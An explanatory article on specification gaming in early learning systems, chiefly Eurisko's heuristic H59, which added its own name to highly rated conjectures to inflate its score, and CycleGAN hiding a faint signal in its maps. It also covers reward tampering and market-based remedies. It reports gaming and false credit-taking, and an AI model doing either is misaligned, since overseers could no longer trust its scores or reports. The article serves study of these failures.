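# Eurisko, CycleGAN and early learning systems that gamed their own evaluation

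## The two programs and how each was scored

Eurisko and CycleGAN are two learning programs that each came to score well without doing what their designers wanted. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976 and published its main results in 1983. He wanted a program that would discover new concepts, and new rules of thumb for discovering more of them, in fields as different as number theory, chip design and war games. CycleGAN came from a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017. It turns images of one kind into images of another, such as horses into zebras, paintings into photographs, and aerial photographs into maps. One of Eurisko's rules got credit for discoveries that other rules had made, and CycleGAN's output images contained a faint hidden signal.

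### What a score measures

A program that improves by trial or by training needs an evaluator to score its results, and selection or training then pushes that score up. An evaluator can be a formula, a stored record, a second program or a person, and it seldom measures the designer's aim directly. A teacher wants pupils to learn the material but marks the homework they hand in, so a pupil who copies a classmate gets the mark without learning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce the term in its title, which means satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a common name for such failures is reward hacking, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) uses.

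The difference between what a designer measures and what they want can be small. In one experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face to the required height without stacking it on the blue block. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers easily leave out such conditions because a person asked to stack two blocks wouldn't need to be told them.

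A measure can also fail because the designer assumed something false about the setting, such as that the system cannot change its own score. Krakovna and colleagues point out that any specification has to exist somewhere, whether as a reward function on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and a system that can reach it may be able to change it. They call this reward tampering. The assumption matters for Eurisko because it kept its ratings in the same editable memory as everything else.

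### Eurisko

Lenat's previous program, AM (for Automated Mathematician), started from the elements of set theory and worked its way to arithmetic and prime numbers. The journalist Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of good concepts among AM's finds then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that AM's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search, suited sets but not the number theory it had moved into. He built Eurisko to address this by storing heuristics as the same kind of data as any other concept, so that the program could study and improve them too.

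In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) calls each such item of data a unit, meaning a named record with labelled fields, or slots. One of his example units describes the energy gun, a weapon in a science-fiction war game. Four of that unit's slots illustrate most of the points relevant here.

| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | defensive weapon, offensive weapon, physical game object | the classes that energy guns belong to |
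| Worth | 100, down from 500 | how useful energy guns are on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400, down from 500 | how useful the unit has been to the program |
| MyCreator | DLenat | the person or heuristic that made the unit |

The prefix "My" marks a fact about the record itself, whereas a slot named Creator would hold the inventor of the gun. Worth and MyWorth both run from 0 to 1000, and both had fallen for reasons Lenat could trace. Simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, and an attempt to find analogies between the gun and other weapons had produced little. Lenat lists factors that affect MyWorth, such as compactness, processor time wasted and the number of fruitful modifications, but gives no formula. A heuristic has no use outside the program, so its two ratings mean much the same thing, and Lenat usually refers only to its Worth.

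Eurisko ran in three nested loops. The outer loop picked a topic, such as games or number theory, and stayed with it for minutes or, rarely, days of processor time. Each topic had its own agenda, a list of proposed tasks with a priority number and reasons for each. The middle loop took the top task, recalculated its priority in case the reasons were out of date, and put it back if it now ranked below the next one. The inner loop gathered the heuristics relevant to the chosen task and ran them. Other things being equal, it preferred specific heuristics to general ones, fast ones to slow ones, and those with high Worth to those with low Worth.

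A log of a run on 20 March 1981, from Lenat (1981), shows how the program recorded priorities, reasons and credit. The second task, finding examples of perfect squares, has a priority of 825. The reason given is that studying a concept properly requires data about it, and a note credits heuristic H7 with proposing the task. The same log contains part of a heuristic for deleting other heuristics that had created bad units. After a task produced new units, this rule looked up the heuristics credited with them, picked out those whose products had led to nothing, and deleted any with a Worth of 175 or less. A heuristic's survival could therefore depend on what the program had recorded under its name.

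Because heuristics were units, one heuristic could rewrite another. Lenat describes how this happened to H12, a rule that had often succeeded. A second heuristic was a rule to generalise any operation with a good record, and a third did this to H12 by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new version registered as potentially relevant far more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it, wrote several new heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake, and recorded how they performed. Two of them lasted, including a rule never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

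Eurisko's rules could also edit ratings, which were entries like any other. In a second log, dated 24 March 1981, Lenat (1981) recorded the program making variants of a heuristic called H1 by altering one slot at a time. One variant differed from H1 in its Worth, which was 535 instead of 711. Nothing improper happened, since the program was trying out changes and this one lowered the number.

Eurisko could also edit its own code. Lenat gave it units for about two hundred common functions of Lisp, the language he had written it in, and for about half of Eurisko's own functions. Eurisko correctly conjectured that one equality test was a stricter version of another, then went through its code swapping the two. Lenat reports that most swaps were useless or introduced bugs, but a few were improvements. He had also stored the main control loop as units so that Eurisko could revise it, but every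 attempt resulted in bugs.

Eurisko's best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament version of the war game Traveller in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. Lenat entered 146 units covering the rules. The program then designed fleets, simulated battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes each, and learned from the results. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982.

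Eurisko won by exploiting loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 aboard and did no harm. Lenat was content with this because he wanted to win the tournament, not learn about real naval warfare. A navy looking for advice on warships would have had to count the same design as specification gaming, because whether a behaviour fits that term depends on somebody's purpose.

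Lenat also evaluated Eurisko's heuristics himself. During the fleet-design work, which took 1,300 hours of processor time, he reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run. He weeded out heuristics he judged invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He credited the tournament win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and thought that neither could have won alone. Both the program's internal ratings and Lenat's taste therefore determined which heuristics lasted in those runs, and the published results do not show which ones Eurisko would have kept without him.

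For four decades hardly anyone could check such accounts against the program, because Lenat kept the source code to himself and later said he had no copy. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes finding the code in November 2023 in a public archive of old Stanford files, where a password had protected Lenat's directories until his death. seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for running Eurisko on a revived version of the original Lisp system.

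### CycleGAN

The usual way to train a network to translate images is to show it matched pairs, such as a map and an aerial photograph of the same streets. Pairs are expensive to collect, and for some tasks they cannot exist, because no one can photograph a particular horse as a zebra. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) instead used two collections of images, X and Y, with no information about which image in one matches which image in the other. In the version most relevant here, X contains aerial photographs and Y contains maps. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained their model on about 1,000 of each in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*.

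CycleGAN consists of four neural networks. Two are generators, which produce images: F turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and G turns a map y into a photograph Gy. (These are Chu and colleagues' letters; Zhu and colleagues use G for the first direction and F for the second.) The other two are discriminators, one for each collection, and their job is to tell real images from generated ones. Training pushes the map discriminator, D, to give high values to real maps and low values to F's maps, and it pushes F to produce maps that receive high values. Zhu and colleagues write the contest as a single quantity, which D's training raises and F's training lowers:

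average of log D(y) over real maps + average of log(1 − D(Fx)) over photographs

A matching term covers G and the photograph discriminator. In practice, CycleGAN used squared errors instead of logarithms, which made training steadier, and each discriminator judged overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels instead of whole images.

These adversarial terms reward realism but do not require a map to match its photograph. F could give every photograph a convincing map of some other neighbourhood and score just as well. Worse, training on the adversarial terms alone often ended in mode collapse, where the generator produces the same output whatever the input.

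Zhu and colleagues therefore added a requirement of cycle consistency. Their comparison is with language: a sentence translated from English into French and back again should come out as it went in. For images, the cycle loss is

||GFx − x|| + ||FGy − y||

averaged over the two collections. GFx is the photograph that G rebuilds from F's map of x, and the double bars add up the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. The loss is zero when every image survives the round trip unchanged. The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial terms and the cycle loss multiplied by a weight, which Zhu and colleagues set at 10 in all their experiments.

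A low cycle loss shows that G can rebuild the photograph from the map, so the map must hold information about the photograph. Chu and colleagues described the hope that the map would hold this information semantically, in its visible elements, with a road drawn where the photograph has a road and a green area where it has a park. Zhu and colleagues stated a more modest purpose, which was to narrow down the possible mappings and keep the two generators from contradicting each other. The formula compares the first picture with the last and places no condition on how the one in between carries the information. G is both one of the translators the designers wanted and part of the instrument that measures F, since F's cycle score depends on what G can do with F's maps. Training adjusts both networks at once to reduce the same cycle loss.

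Zhu and colleagues tested whether the cycle loss helped by removing parts of the objective. The task was to turn photographs of city streets into label maps, images that mark each pixel as road, car, building and so on. The full system labelled 58% of pixels correctly, compared with 10% for the cycle loss alone and 53% for the adversarial terms alone. The adversarial-only version reached 53% even though it had collapsed and produced identical label maps for every photograph, presumably because street scenes have much the same layout. A stricter measure, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes, separated the full system (0.16) more clearly from the collapsed one (0.07). So the cycle loss did help, but a network that ignores its input can still score well on a reasonable-sounding measure like pixel accuracy.

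CycleGAN's developers also asked people to pick the real image from pairs of one real and one generated image. CycleGAN's maps fooled the participants in 23.2% of trials, while no competing method that learned from unpaired images got above 2.6%. The participants judged finished networks, and their answers were not used in training. During training, two discriminators and a formula scored CycleGAN's output.

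### In what sense the two are non-evolutionary

CycleGAN learns by gradient descent, not evolutionary search. For every adjustable number in the networks, the training procedure calculates how a slight change would affect the loss, then moves all of the numbers a small step in the direction that improves it. Zhu and colleagues did this one image at a time, over 200 passes through the data. Standard evolutionary search instead keeps a population of candidate solutions, changes them at random, scores each one, and uses the best to produce the next generation.

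Eurisko is a borderline case. Lenat described the fleet design as a "heuristically-guided evolution process", and Johnson compared the way the program worked to genetic evolution. Eurisko began with a fleet of twenty large ships and a set of mutation operators that altered the number of ships, their size and their weapons. The first mutations were random, and fleets that won replaced fleets that lost. The March 1981 logs also repeatedly record that, when editing heuristics, Eurisko chose the slot to change at random.

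Eurisko was distinctive in drawing general rules from its results. After a battle, it compared the two fleets, proposed several rules that would each have favoured the winner, and checked them against the records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others, and had them fight. The surviving rules then limited which mutations it would try next. This process follows the model of discovery in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), a cycle of gathering data, noticing regularities, testing hypotheses and defining new concepts, with new heuristics occasionally derived from hindsight.

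Lenat thought that the guidance made the difference. He reports that when he applied Eurisko to a simulation of competing animals, random mutation produced almost no progress, but progress was rapid once heuristics steered the mutations. *EURISKO* gives no figures for this comparison. By his account, Eurisko varied and selected its designs as evolution does, but heuristics guided most of the variation. That distinguishes it from standard evolutionary search. Someone who counts every cycle of variation and selection as evolution would still call it evolutionary, and Lenat's own wording supports that view.

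## Lenat's report of the heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

The only first-hand account of Eurisko's credit-taking rule is six sentences long. It appears near the end of Lenat's 1983 paper, in a passage on the study of heuristics, where Eurisko's task was to learn rules about how to learn rules. Lenat warned that strange "bugs" can arise when a program works at that level. His two examples were the credit-taking rule, which he called H59, and a rule that condemned every heuristic the program had made.

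### H59

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created. Its Worth quickly reached 999 out of a maximum of 1000, while two ordinary heuristics in Lenat's log of 20 March 1981 had Worths of 700 and 705. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but when they examined the rule, they could not see why its Worth was so high. They monitored it carefully and found that whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

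Eurisko evidently rewarded heuristics for the discoveries recorded under their names. Lenat wanted Worth to identify rules that helped the program find things, but by Johnson's account this one performed no useful function at all. This is credit capture, in which a rule's score rises because it is credited with results that other rules produced. It is also a plain case of specification gaming. Unlike the warships with 101 crew, which had at least helped Lenat win a tournament as he wanted, this rule was of no use to him.

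Lenat reports no damage from H59, but its inflated Worth could have caused some. Because Eurisko favoured heuristics with high Worth, H59 would have taken precedence over the rules that actually made the discoveries, and the rule for generalising successful operations could have used it as a parent for new heuristics. The deletion rule in the March log would not have removed H59, since its Worth was far above the cut-off and the units bearing its name were good.

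Lenat found this type of "finessing" particularly difficult to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included any check added to remove false names. Lenat gives this access as a general reason why safeguards would fail, but does not report that any rule ever disabled one. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, though he does not describe what that code did or how well it worked. The meta-level was a little at odds with his design, because he had argued earlier in the same paper that a program has no need to separate rules about rules from ordinary ones.

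### How a rule with no finds can come out on top

Lenat did not publish the formula that turned credit into Worth, so the rules, ratings and awards in this ledger are invented. Rules A, B and C search for conjectures. Rule P only adds its name to conjectures that already have a rating of 700 or more.

| Conjecture | Rating | Found by | Names on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | A | A, P |
| 2 | 300 | A | A |
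| 3 | 900 | B | B, P |
| 4 | 850 | C | C, P |
| 5 | 200 | B | B |
| 6 | 750 | A | A, P |

Suppose every rule starts with a Worth of 500. A rule gains 100 points each time its name appears on a conjecture rated 700 or more, and loses 50 each time it appears on a lower-rated one.

| Rule | Good conjectures it found | Final Worth |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 900 |
| A | 2 | 650 |
| C | 1 | 600 |
| B | 1 | 550 |

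P wins because it gets credit for every good conjecture, while each working rule gets credit only for its own. P is also never penalized for a failure, because it adds its name after the rating is known, whereas the names of A and B were attached to their conjectures beforehand. Another good conjecture from any of the three would take P to the top of the scale.

P stays in first place under some changes to how points are awarded. If the names on a conjecture split the 100 points equally, P finishes with 700, against 550 for A and C and 500 for B. The rule that made each good find now loses half its reward to P. If a rule's Worth is instead the average rating of the conjectures with its name on them, C comes first with 850, followed by P with 825, A with 617 and B with 550. P still beats A and B, which made real discoveries, but loses to C, which had one excellent find and no failures.

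Eurisko probably calculated ratings by adding up credit rather than averaging it, because H59 reached a rating of 999. An average would be that high only if nearly every conjecture H59 took credit for had a rating of about 999, while a running total with a ceiling could easily reach it. The paper does not specify how much credit each discovery added.

### Misplaced credit in the log of March 1981

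The log of 20 March 1981 shows how Eurisko recorded credit, although H59 does not appear in it. A heuristic called H1 looked for operations that usually failed but occasionally did very well, and proposed making more specialised versions of them. Its code for proposing a task included an instruction to credit H1, with the name written in as a fixed word. Nothing in the log indicates that Eurisko checked that name against the rule that was running.

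During that run Eurisko accidentally credited one heuristic with another's proposal. It had made five variants of H1, named H1-1 to H1-5. Later H1 and its variants each made a conjecture about H1 and proposed a task. Four of the variants received credit under their own names, but the credit for H1-2's proposal went to H1. Eurisko had made H1-2 by changing a word in the instruction that proposed tasks, and the new version still contained the name H1. The changed word makes H1-2's proposal easy to recognise in the log.

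A few tasks later, Eurisko edited the same part of the code again and produced a rule that would credit its own proposals to H1-2. In both cases the new rule gave credit away rather than taking it, but the errors show that random editing could change where the credit went. To behave like H59, a rule would also have needed to look for conjectures with a high Worth and attach its own name to them.

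The log may also show how Eurisko rewarded heuristics. H1's Worth rose from 705 at task 143 to 707 at task 151. In between, Eurisko created two new units from tasks that it credited partly to H1, although H1-2 had really proposed one of those tasks. The rise is consistent with a gain of one point per unit, but two readings are too few to establish a formula, and something else may have raised the number.

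The log is clearer about how H1 rated the conjectures it made:

Worth of conjecture = average of (how close the operation's success rate was to 1 in 10) and (the average Worth of H1 and the operation)

Part of a conjecture's rating therefore came from the rating of the rule that had made it. If a highly rated conjecture then raised its discoverer's Worth, the two ratings could raise each other without any new evidence that either the conjecture or the rule was good. H59 used the conjectures' ratings to choose which ones to put its name on, so it could rely on other parts of the program to identify good ideas.

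### The rule that condemned machine-made rules

Lenat thought his second bug even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by Eurisko, the program came up with a heuristic which stated that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that it should eliminate them. Eurisko could identify them by their MyCreator slots. The new heuristic was itself machine-made, and the problem ended when Eurisko, by luck, chose it as one of the first to eliminate.

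Lenat does not say how many other heuristics Eurisko eliminated before this heuristic. If Eurisko had reached this one last, it could have lost every rule it had learned, including those it had made to avoid repeating past mistakes.

*EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), a draft description of the program in Lenat's Stanford files, had already raised the possibility that a rule might delete itself. Its example is a heuristic that destroys any unit for which the program has to keep too many running statistics. The draft says this rule might eventually apply to itself.

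The condemning rule did not raise its own score, so it was not gaming anything, but it helps explain why H59 was the harder problem. Both rules could act on themselves because heuristics and their targets were the same kind of data. A rule that destroys itself soon stops having any effect, even if nobody notices, while one that raises its own rating becomes more likely to survive and run. The program therefore tended to keep rules like H59 whether or not they were useful, and people had to look at the rule to find out what was wrong.

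### How the story changed in retelling

Johnson's account appeared in August 1984, a year after Lenat's paper. In his version, Lenat noticed during one run that the number in a new heuristic's Worth slot kept rising. The heuristic went through the pool of new concepts, found those with the highest Worth, and inserted its own name in their MyCreator slots. Johnson wrote that it had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". He doesn't mention the name H59 or the figure 999.

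The most obvious difference is that Johnson says the rule claimed credit for concepts, while Lenat says it claimed credit for conjectures. The two accounts may not conflict. In the March log, H1 creates a new unit for each conjecture it makes and gives that unit a Worth, so conjectures were stored in much the same form as other concepts. Johnson, a journalist, could reasonably have used the more general word.

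It is harder to tell which slot H59 changed. Lenat's phrase "one of the discoverers" suggests a list of names, but MyCreator recorded a unit's original maker, which suggests a single entry. The phrase better fits Creditors, a different record that the deletion rule in the March log read as a list of names for each unit. If H59 wrote its name there, it was altering the same record that Eurisko used to decide which heuristics to delete.

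Johnson interviewed Lenat, but he also quoted the 1983 paper at length and took his description of the first tournament battle from it. His paragraph about the cheating rule could have come from the interview, the paper or both, so it cannot count as independent confirmation of Lenat's account. Johnson also describes a related bug that is not in Lenat's paragraph, in which some mutant heuristics did little more than trigger themselves again and again, trapping the program in an infinite loop.

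In Lenat's report, H59 took part of the credit for conjectures, which are statements about a subject, such as Eurisko's conjecture that one Lisp equality test was a stricter version of another. Later writers described it differently. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, who wrote in the 1980s about organising computation like a market, say it took credit for other heuristics. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro's essay on how self-improving systems would behave, says it took credit for "highly rated rules". The mistake is easy to make, because Eurisko's heuristics were also units with ratings and creators, and the same trick might have worked on them. Lenat's version should take precedence, since he was the only one of them who was there.

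Small details of the tournament story have become more definite in the same way. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules for 1982 "a week or so" before the event. According to an encyclopedia-style entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, the organisers changed the rules one week before the competition. The difference is minor, but it shows that repetition can make an account more exact without anyone having checked it.

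In another popular story, Eurisko decides during an overnight run to do nothing. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, attributes it to Lenat's 1983 paper, but neither that paper nor Johnson's article contains it. Lenat does mention overnight runs, and later in the paper he describes the rule that led to its own deletion. Someone may have combined the two, but the story's origin remains unknown. Without an earlier source, it should not count as something Eurisko did.

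### How good the evidence is

Lenat claims that Eurisko's rating system could reward a rule for discoveries falsely credited to it, and that Eurisko came up with such a rule by itself. These claims need different kinds of support.

The March log makes the first claim easy to believe. Heuristics attached credit to named rules, random edits could change the names, and another heuristic used credit to decide what to delete. The only evidence for the second claim is Lenat's word. He gives no code or date for H59 and doesn't say which heuristic created it or from what. He also doesn't say which subject Eurisko was working on, how many conjectures H59 added its name to, or what its Worth was before it began to rise.

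If Lenat numbered heuristics in order, H59 dates from the spring of 1981. The numbered heuristics in the log of 20 March 1981 run only to H12, and the three he added for the Traveller game are H61, H62 and H63. He created the energy gun unit for the same game on 4 June 1981. But in the March log, Eurisko named its own heuristics after their parents, as with H1-2, so a machine-made rule called plain H59 must have got its name in some other way. An earlier version of the program may also have used a different numbering.

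Lenat's other results often had outside witnesses. Opponents and organisers saw the tournament, and Lenat cites a report of the 1981 competition in a magazine for Traveller players. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, worked with him on the chip designs and judged what the program produced. Eurisko also exposed a small bug in the Xerox version of Lisp, which Lenat says was fixed immediately. But the only witnesses to H59 were the unnamed colleagues Lenat includes in his "we".

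Johnson reports about 10,000 simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each, and Lenat reports 1,300 hours of processor time for the fleet work. These figures agree, since they average just under 8 minutes per battle. Both probably came from Lenat, so the agreement shows only that he was consistent.

Critics had already questioned Lenat's account of AM, the program before Eurisko. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the techniques behind AM's impressive performance were obscure, which made it a poor basis for further research. *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, a Paraprogramming Dispatches blog post that collects Lenat's papers, says part of the trouble arose because he described AM in informal pseudocode, which critics misread. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*.

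The 1983 paper attributes AM's success to the close relationship between Lisp and mathematics. AM defined each mathematical concept by a short piece of Lisp code, and because of this relationship, changing the code at random often produced another meaningful concept. For example, replacing the word "set" with "list" in a test for sets of sets produces a valid test for lists of lists. Seen this way, Lenat wrote, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". The same random changes to heuristics, which then consisted of large blocks of code, almost always produced rubbish.

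Lenat's descriptions were hard to check and sometimes left out important details, so his summary of H59's behaviour may have simplified what the code did. But he was willing to report failures. He admits, for example, that Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. H59 was another embarrassment for the program, since it showed that a near-perfect rating could be meaningless. Lenat might also have enjoyed telling a story about a surprisingly clever machine, but neither motive is a reason to think he made it up.

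It is harder to say how much of Eurisko's behaviour was its own. Lenat reported that after about 500 hours of work on mathematics, the program had considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot. People then inspected the results and agreed. Lenat also tidied most of the number theory concepts by hand, for example by replacing an inefficient factoring method with a fast one. He intervened more in the fleet runs, which he reviewed each morning, so he took 60% of the credit for the tournament win.

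Jürgen Schmidhuber, who works on self-improving programs, has objected that Eurisko's user supplied the real evaluation. H59 partly supports his objection, because the program's own evaluator gave the rule nearly the highest possible mark and people had to find out that the mark was wrong. But the internal ratings also had effects of their own. If only Lenat's taste had raised a heuristic's Worth, a rule he didn't understand would not have reached 999.

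Kenneth Haase's Cyrano, a later program that reworked Eurisko's ideas, also cannot settle whether a particular rule appeared in Lenat's program around 1981. A new implementation can test whether this kind of discovery works in general, but checking what Lenat's program produced requires his code or his records.

### The recovered program

In December 1996, while Lenat was still alive, Robin Hanson (1996) said in a mailing-list message, *Re: Creative AI Shortcut?*, that he had a printed copy of Lenat's code somewhere and that it wasn't especially transparent. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been unable to find any account of the program's internal details. No analysis of H59 seems to have come of that copy.

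In his thesis, Lenat listed the files that made up AM and jokingly told readers which ones to take if they wanted to steal it. White_Flame searched for those file names and found the electronic files, with AM, Eurisko and Traveller material mixed together. The code was dense and often uncommented, and it was hard to tell which files belonged to which program. White_Flame thought the code might be complete, and later added that seveno4's revived version had needed "almost no changes".

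Neither White_Flame's account nor seveno4's instructions mention H59, and nobody appears to have published a rerun that reproduced it. The simplest first step is to search the files for a unit with that name. Its code would show whether it claimed credit for conjectures or other units as well, which record it altered, and whether it added its name or replaced someone else's. The code that updates Worth would be nearly as useful, because it would provide real amounts to replace the invented ones in the ledger above.

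Waiting for the program to produce H59 again would be a much weaker test. Eurisko made many of its choices at random, so two runs from the same starting point could diverge. Lenat also intervened while it ran. In the March log he interrupts the program, inspects one of its heuristics, and repairs a function that had no stopping condition. A rerun without these interventions would not follow the same path. If a similar rule appeared, that would be strong evidence for Lenat's claim that Eurisko could produce one unaided. If none appeared after many runs, that would count against the claim only to the extent that the version and starting conditions were close to his.

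Someone could also test this without relying on luck by writing a rule like H59 by hand, adding it to the running program and watching its Worth. A rapid rise towards 999 would confirm that the rating system had the weakness Lenat described, but would not show that Eurisko had discovered it. If the rule's Worth did not change, the protected code might be the reason, so the experimenter would need to check whether the recovered version already contained that code.

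The main uncertainty is which version of Eurisko was recovered. In the March log Lenat loads a file called EUR, and seveno4's instructions also begin with a file of that name, so the recovered program may be closely related to the one in the log. But Lenat later ran Eurisko on Xerox 1100 machines, and the Stanford archive may not contain all of that work. Programmers on those machines could save all of memory as a snapshot instead of keeping source files. If H59 or the protected code existed only in such a snapshot, it may be lost.

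## Remedies proposed for credit capture

*Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) used H59, which Lenat had described five years earlier, to argue for a different way of rewarding the parts of a program. Miller and Drexler compared several systems whose members vary and compete, including living things, markets and Eurisko, and asked which strategy would come to dominate each one. Their answer was "productive and wary" for an ideal market and "self-rewarding" for Eurisko.

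### How rules could reward each other

A rule's rating affected how much processor time it got, so Miller and Drexler treated ratings as claims on a shared resource. They described rules that raised their own ratings as parasites, because these rules took processor time from others without contributing anything.

Lenat responded by putting some code where the rest of Eurisko could not change it. Miller and Drexler argued that this would stop parasites only if the protected code included every rule that assigned ratings. If even one were left unprotected, Eurisko might edit it into a rule that gave unearned high ratings. But protecting all of them would lock in the standards Lenat had first written, and he had built Eurisko to escape the limits of AM's fixed heuristics.

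Miller and Drexler thought a ban on self-reward would fail too, because rules could come to reward each other. Suppose one rule, a judge, tends to rate rule R highly, and a random edit makes R pass some of its resources back to the judge. The judge gains influence, so its rating of R counts for more and R has more to pass back. They call this transfer a "kickback". Unlike a bribe, it increases the judge's influence without changing its ratings. Nobody has to plan the arrangement, since the program will tend to keep any pair of rules that happens to form this way.

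### A currency that rules cannot create

Miller and Drexler proposed replacing ratings with money that rules could pass to each other but not create. A rule would pay for the processor time and storage it used. If it called on another rule, it would pay that rule's running costs, plus a royalty to the rules that had created it. Where several rules had helped to create another, they would hold shares in it and split its income as agreed beforehand. A rule that ran out of money would drop out.

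Funders outside the program, such as its human users, would return the fees to circulation, paying only for end results. Rules inside the program could still invest in unfinished work, but would lose their money if it failed. Standards for judging unfinished work could therefore keep changing, which frozen judges would not allow.

The numbers in the following ledger are invented. Rules X, Y and Z only endorse one another in a ring. In the first version, an endorsement adds 20 points to the recipient's rating and takes nothing from the endorser. In the second, the endorser pays the 20 from its own money, and every rule also pays 10 a round for processor time. A fourth rule, W, pays the same fee but earns 15 a round from an outside funder for useful results.

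| Rounds completed | Rating of each ring member, free endorsements | Money of each ring member | Money of the whole ring | Money of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 90 | 270 | 105 |
| 5 | 200 | 50 | 150 | 125 |
| 10 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

The payments of 20 cancel out, so the ring loses 30 a round in fees however much its members pay each other. Uneven payments would only change which member runs out first.

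The ring can survive on money from outside. Suppose W buys a worthless service from it for 30 a round. The ring now breaks even, while W loses 25 a round and goes broke after four rounds. If W earned 50 a round from the funder instead of 15, it could support the ring indefinitely and still gain 10 a round. Miller and Drexler relied on competition to eliminate such arrangements. A rival that did W's work without paying the ring would gain 40 a round, so it could charge less than W.

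A fixed supply of money alone would not have stopped H59. In the earlier ledger, rule P still ranked first when the rules named on each conjecture split a fixed 100 points, because P could add its name to any record. The proposal therefore also needs secure ownership, which Miller and Drexler wanted the computer to enforce as strictly as a law of physics. With the shares settled in advance, H59 could have joined the list of discoverers only by buying a place from the existing owners.

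Miller and Drexler admitted that fraud would remain. Simple ownership checks can prevent theft, but a program that policed fraud would have to understand every agreement between rules and recognise when the seller had broken it. They expected buyers to protect themselves by checking what they bought, avoiding sellers that had cheated them, and relying on reputations.

Those defences do not help if the funder's own criterion is wrong. Miller and Drexler wrote that selection would favour rules that met the funders' criteria, whatever these were. If a funder measured the wrong thing, a rule could earn genuine money by specification gaming.

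### The Hayek machine

Miller and Drexler called many of their points hypotheses and recommended testing them by building such systems. Part of the idea already existed in a learning system that Schmidhuber designed in 1987, in which agents (small component programs) could transfer credit but not create it. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber write in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that these agents could still steal from each other. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, credit the computer scientist Eric Baum with adding strict property rights in a program called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek.

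Baum and Durdanovic (2000) report the fullest test in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*. They cite Miller and Drexler for their principles and name Eurisko as a system without property rights. In the test, agents solve a puzzle by taking turns, with an auction before each turn. Each agent works out the position its moves would produce and bids its estimate of that position's value, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, makes its moves, and owns the puzzle until the next auction. Whoever owns the puzzle when it is solved collects the reward.

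Agents also pay a small tax on the instructions they run and drop out if their wealth falls below their starting capital. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting money, and take a share of the copies' profits, typically a tenth.

Baum and Durdanovic list the winning bids for one instance of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player moves cars out of the way so that a marked car can leave a crowded grid. The reward was 13. Leaving out taxes and profit shares, the bids imply these gains and losses:

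| Agent | Paid | Received | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.749 to the system | 7.369 from A1011 | +0.620 |
| A1011 | 7.369 to A1052 | 9.208 from A1006 | +1.839 |
| A1006 | 9.208 to A1011 | 13.741 from A1198 | +4.533 |
| A1198 | 13.741 to A1006 | 13 as the reward | −0.741 |

The four results add up to 6.251, the reward minus the first payment, so no money was created. H59 gained credit by adding its name to a conjecture that already had a high rating. An agent that acted equally late here would have to pay nearly the full value of the solution. A1198 acted last, paid slightly too much, and lost money.

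The main test was Blocks World, in which the program had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks, and received a reward only for a complete copy. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks of 200 blocks, using sequences of hundreds of agents. That version had a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks. Without that function, the program managed stacks of about 50. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried got no further than stacks of eight, even with the function. On Rubik's cube, the program learned to unscramble about half the cube and then stopped improving.

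The runs most relevant to H59 are those in which the rules failed. More than once, bugs in the code let agents create money. The agents immediately exploited this, and cooperation on the puzzles disappeared. Giving new agents money from outside the economy had the same effect. When a lottery weighted by the bids chose each winner, which broke property rights, the machine never solved problems with more than six blocks. Baum and Durdanovic give no scores for the runs with created money, but they saw the effect repeatedly, and Miller and Drexler's analysis predicts it.

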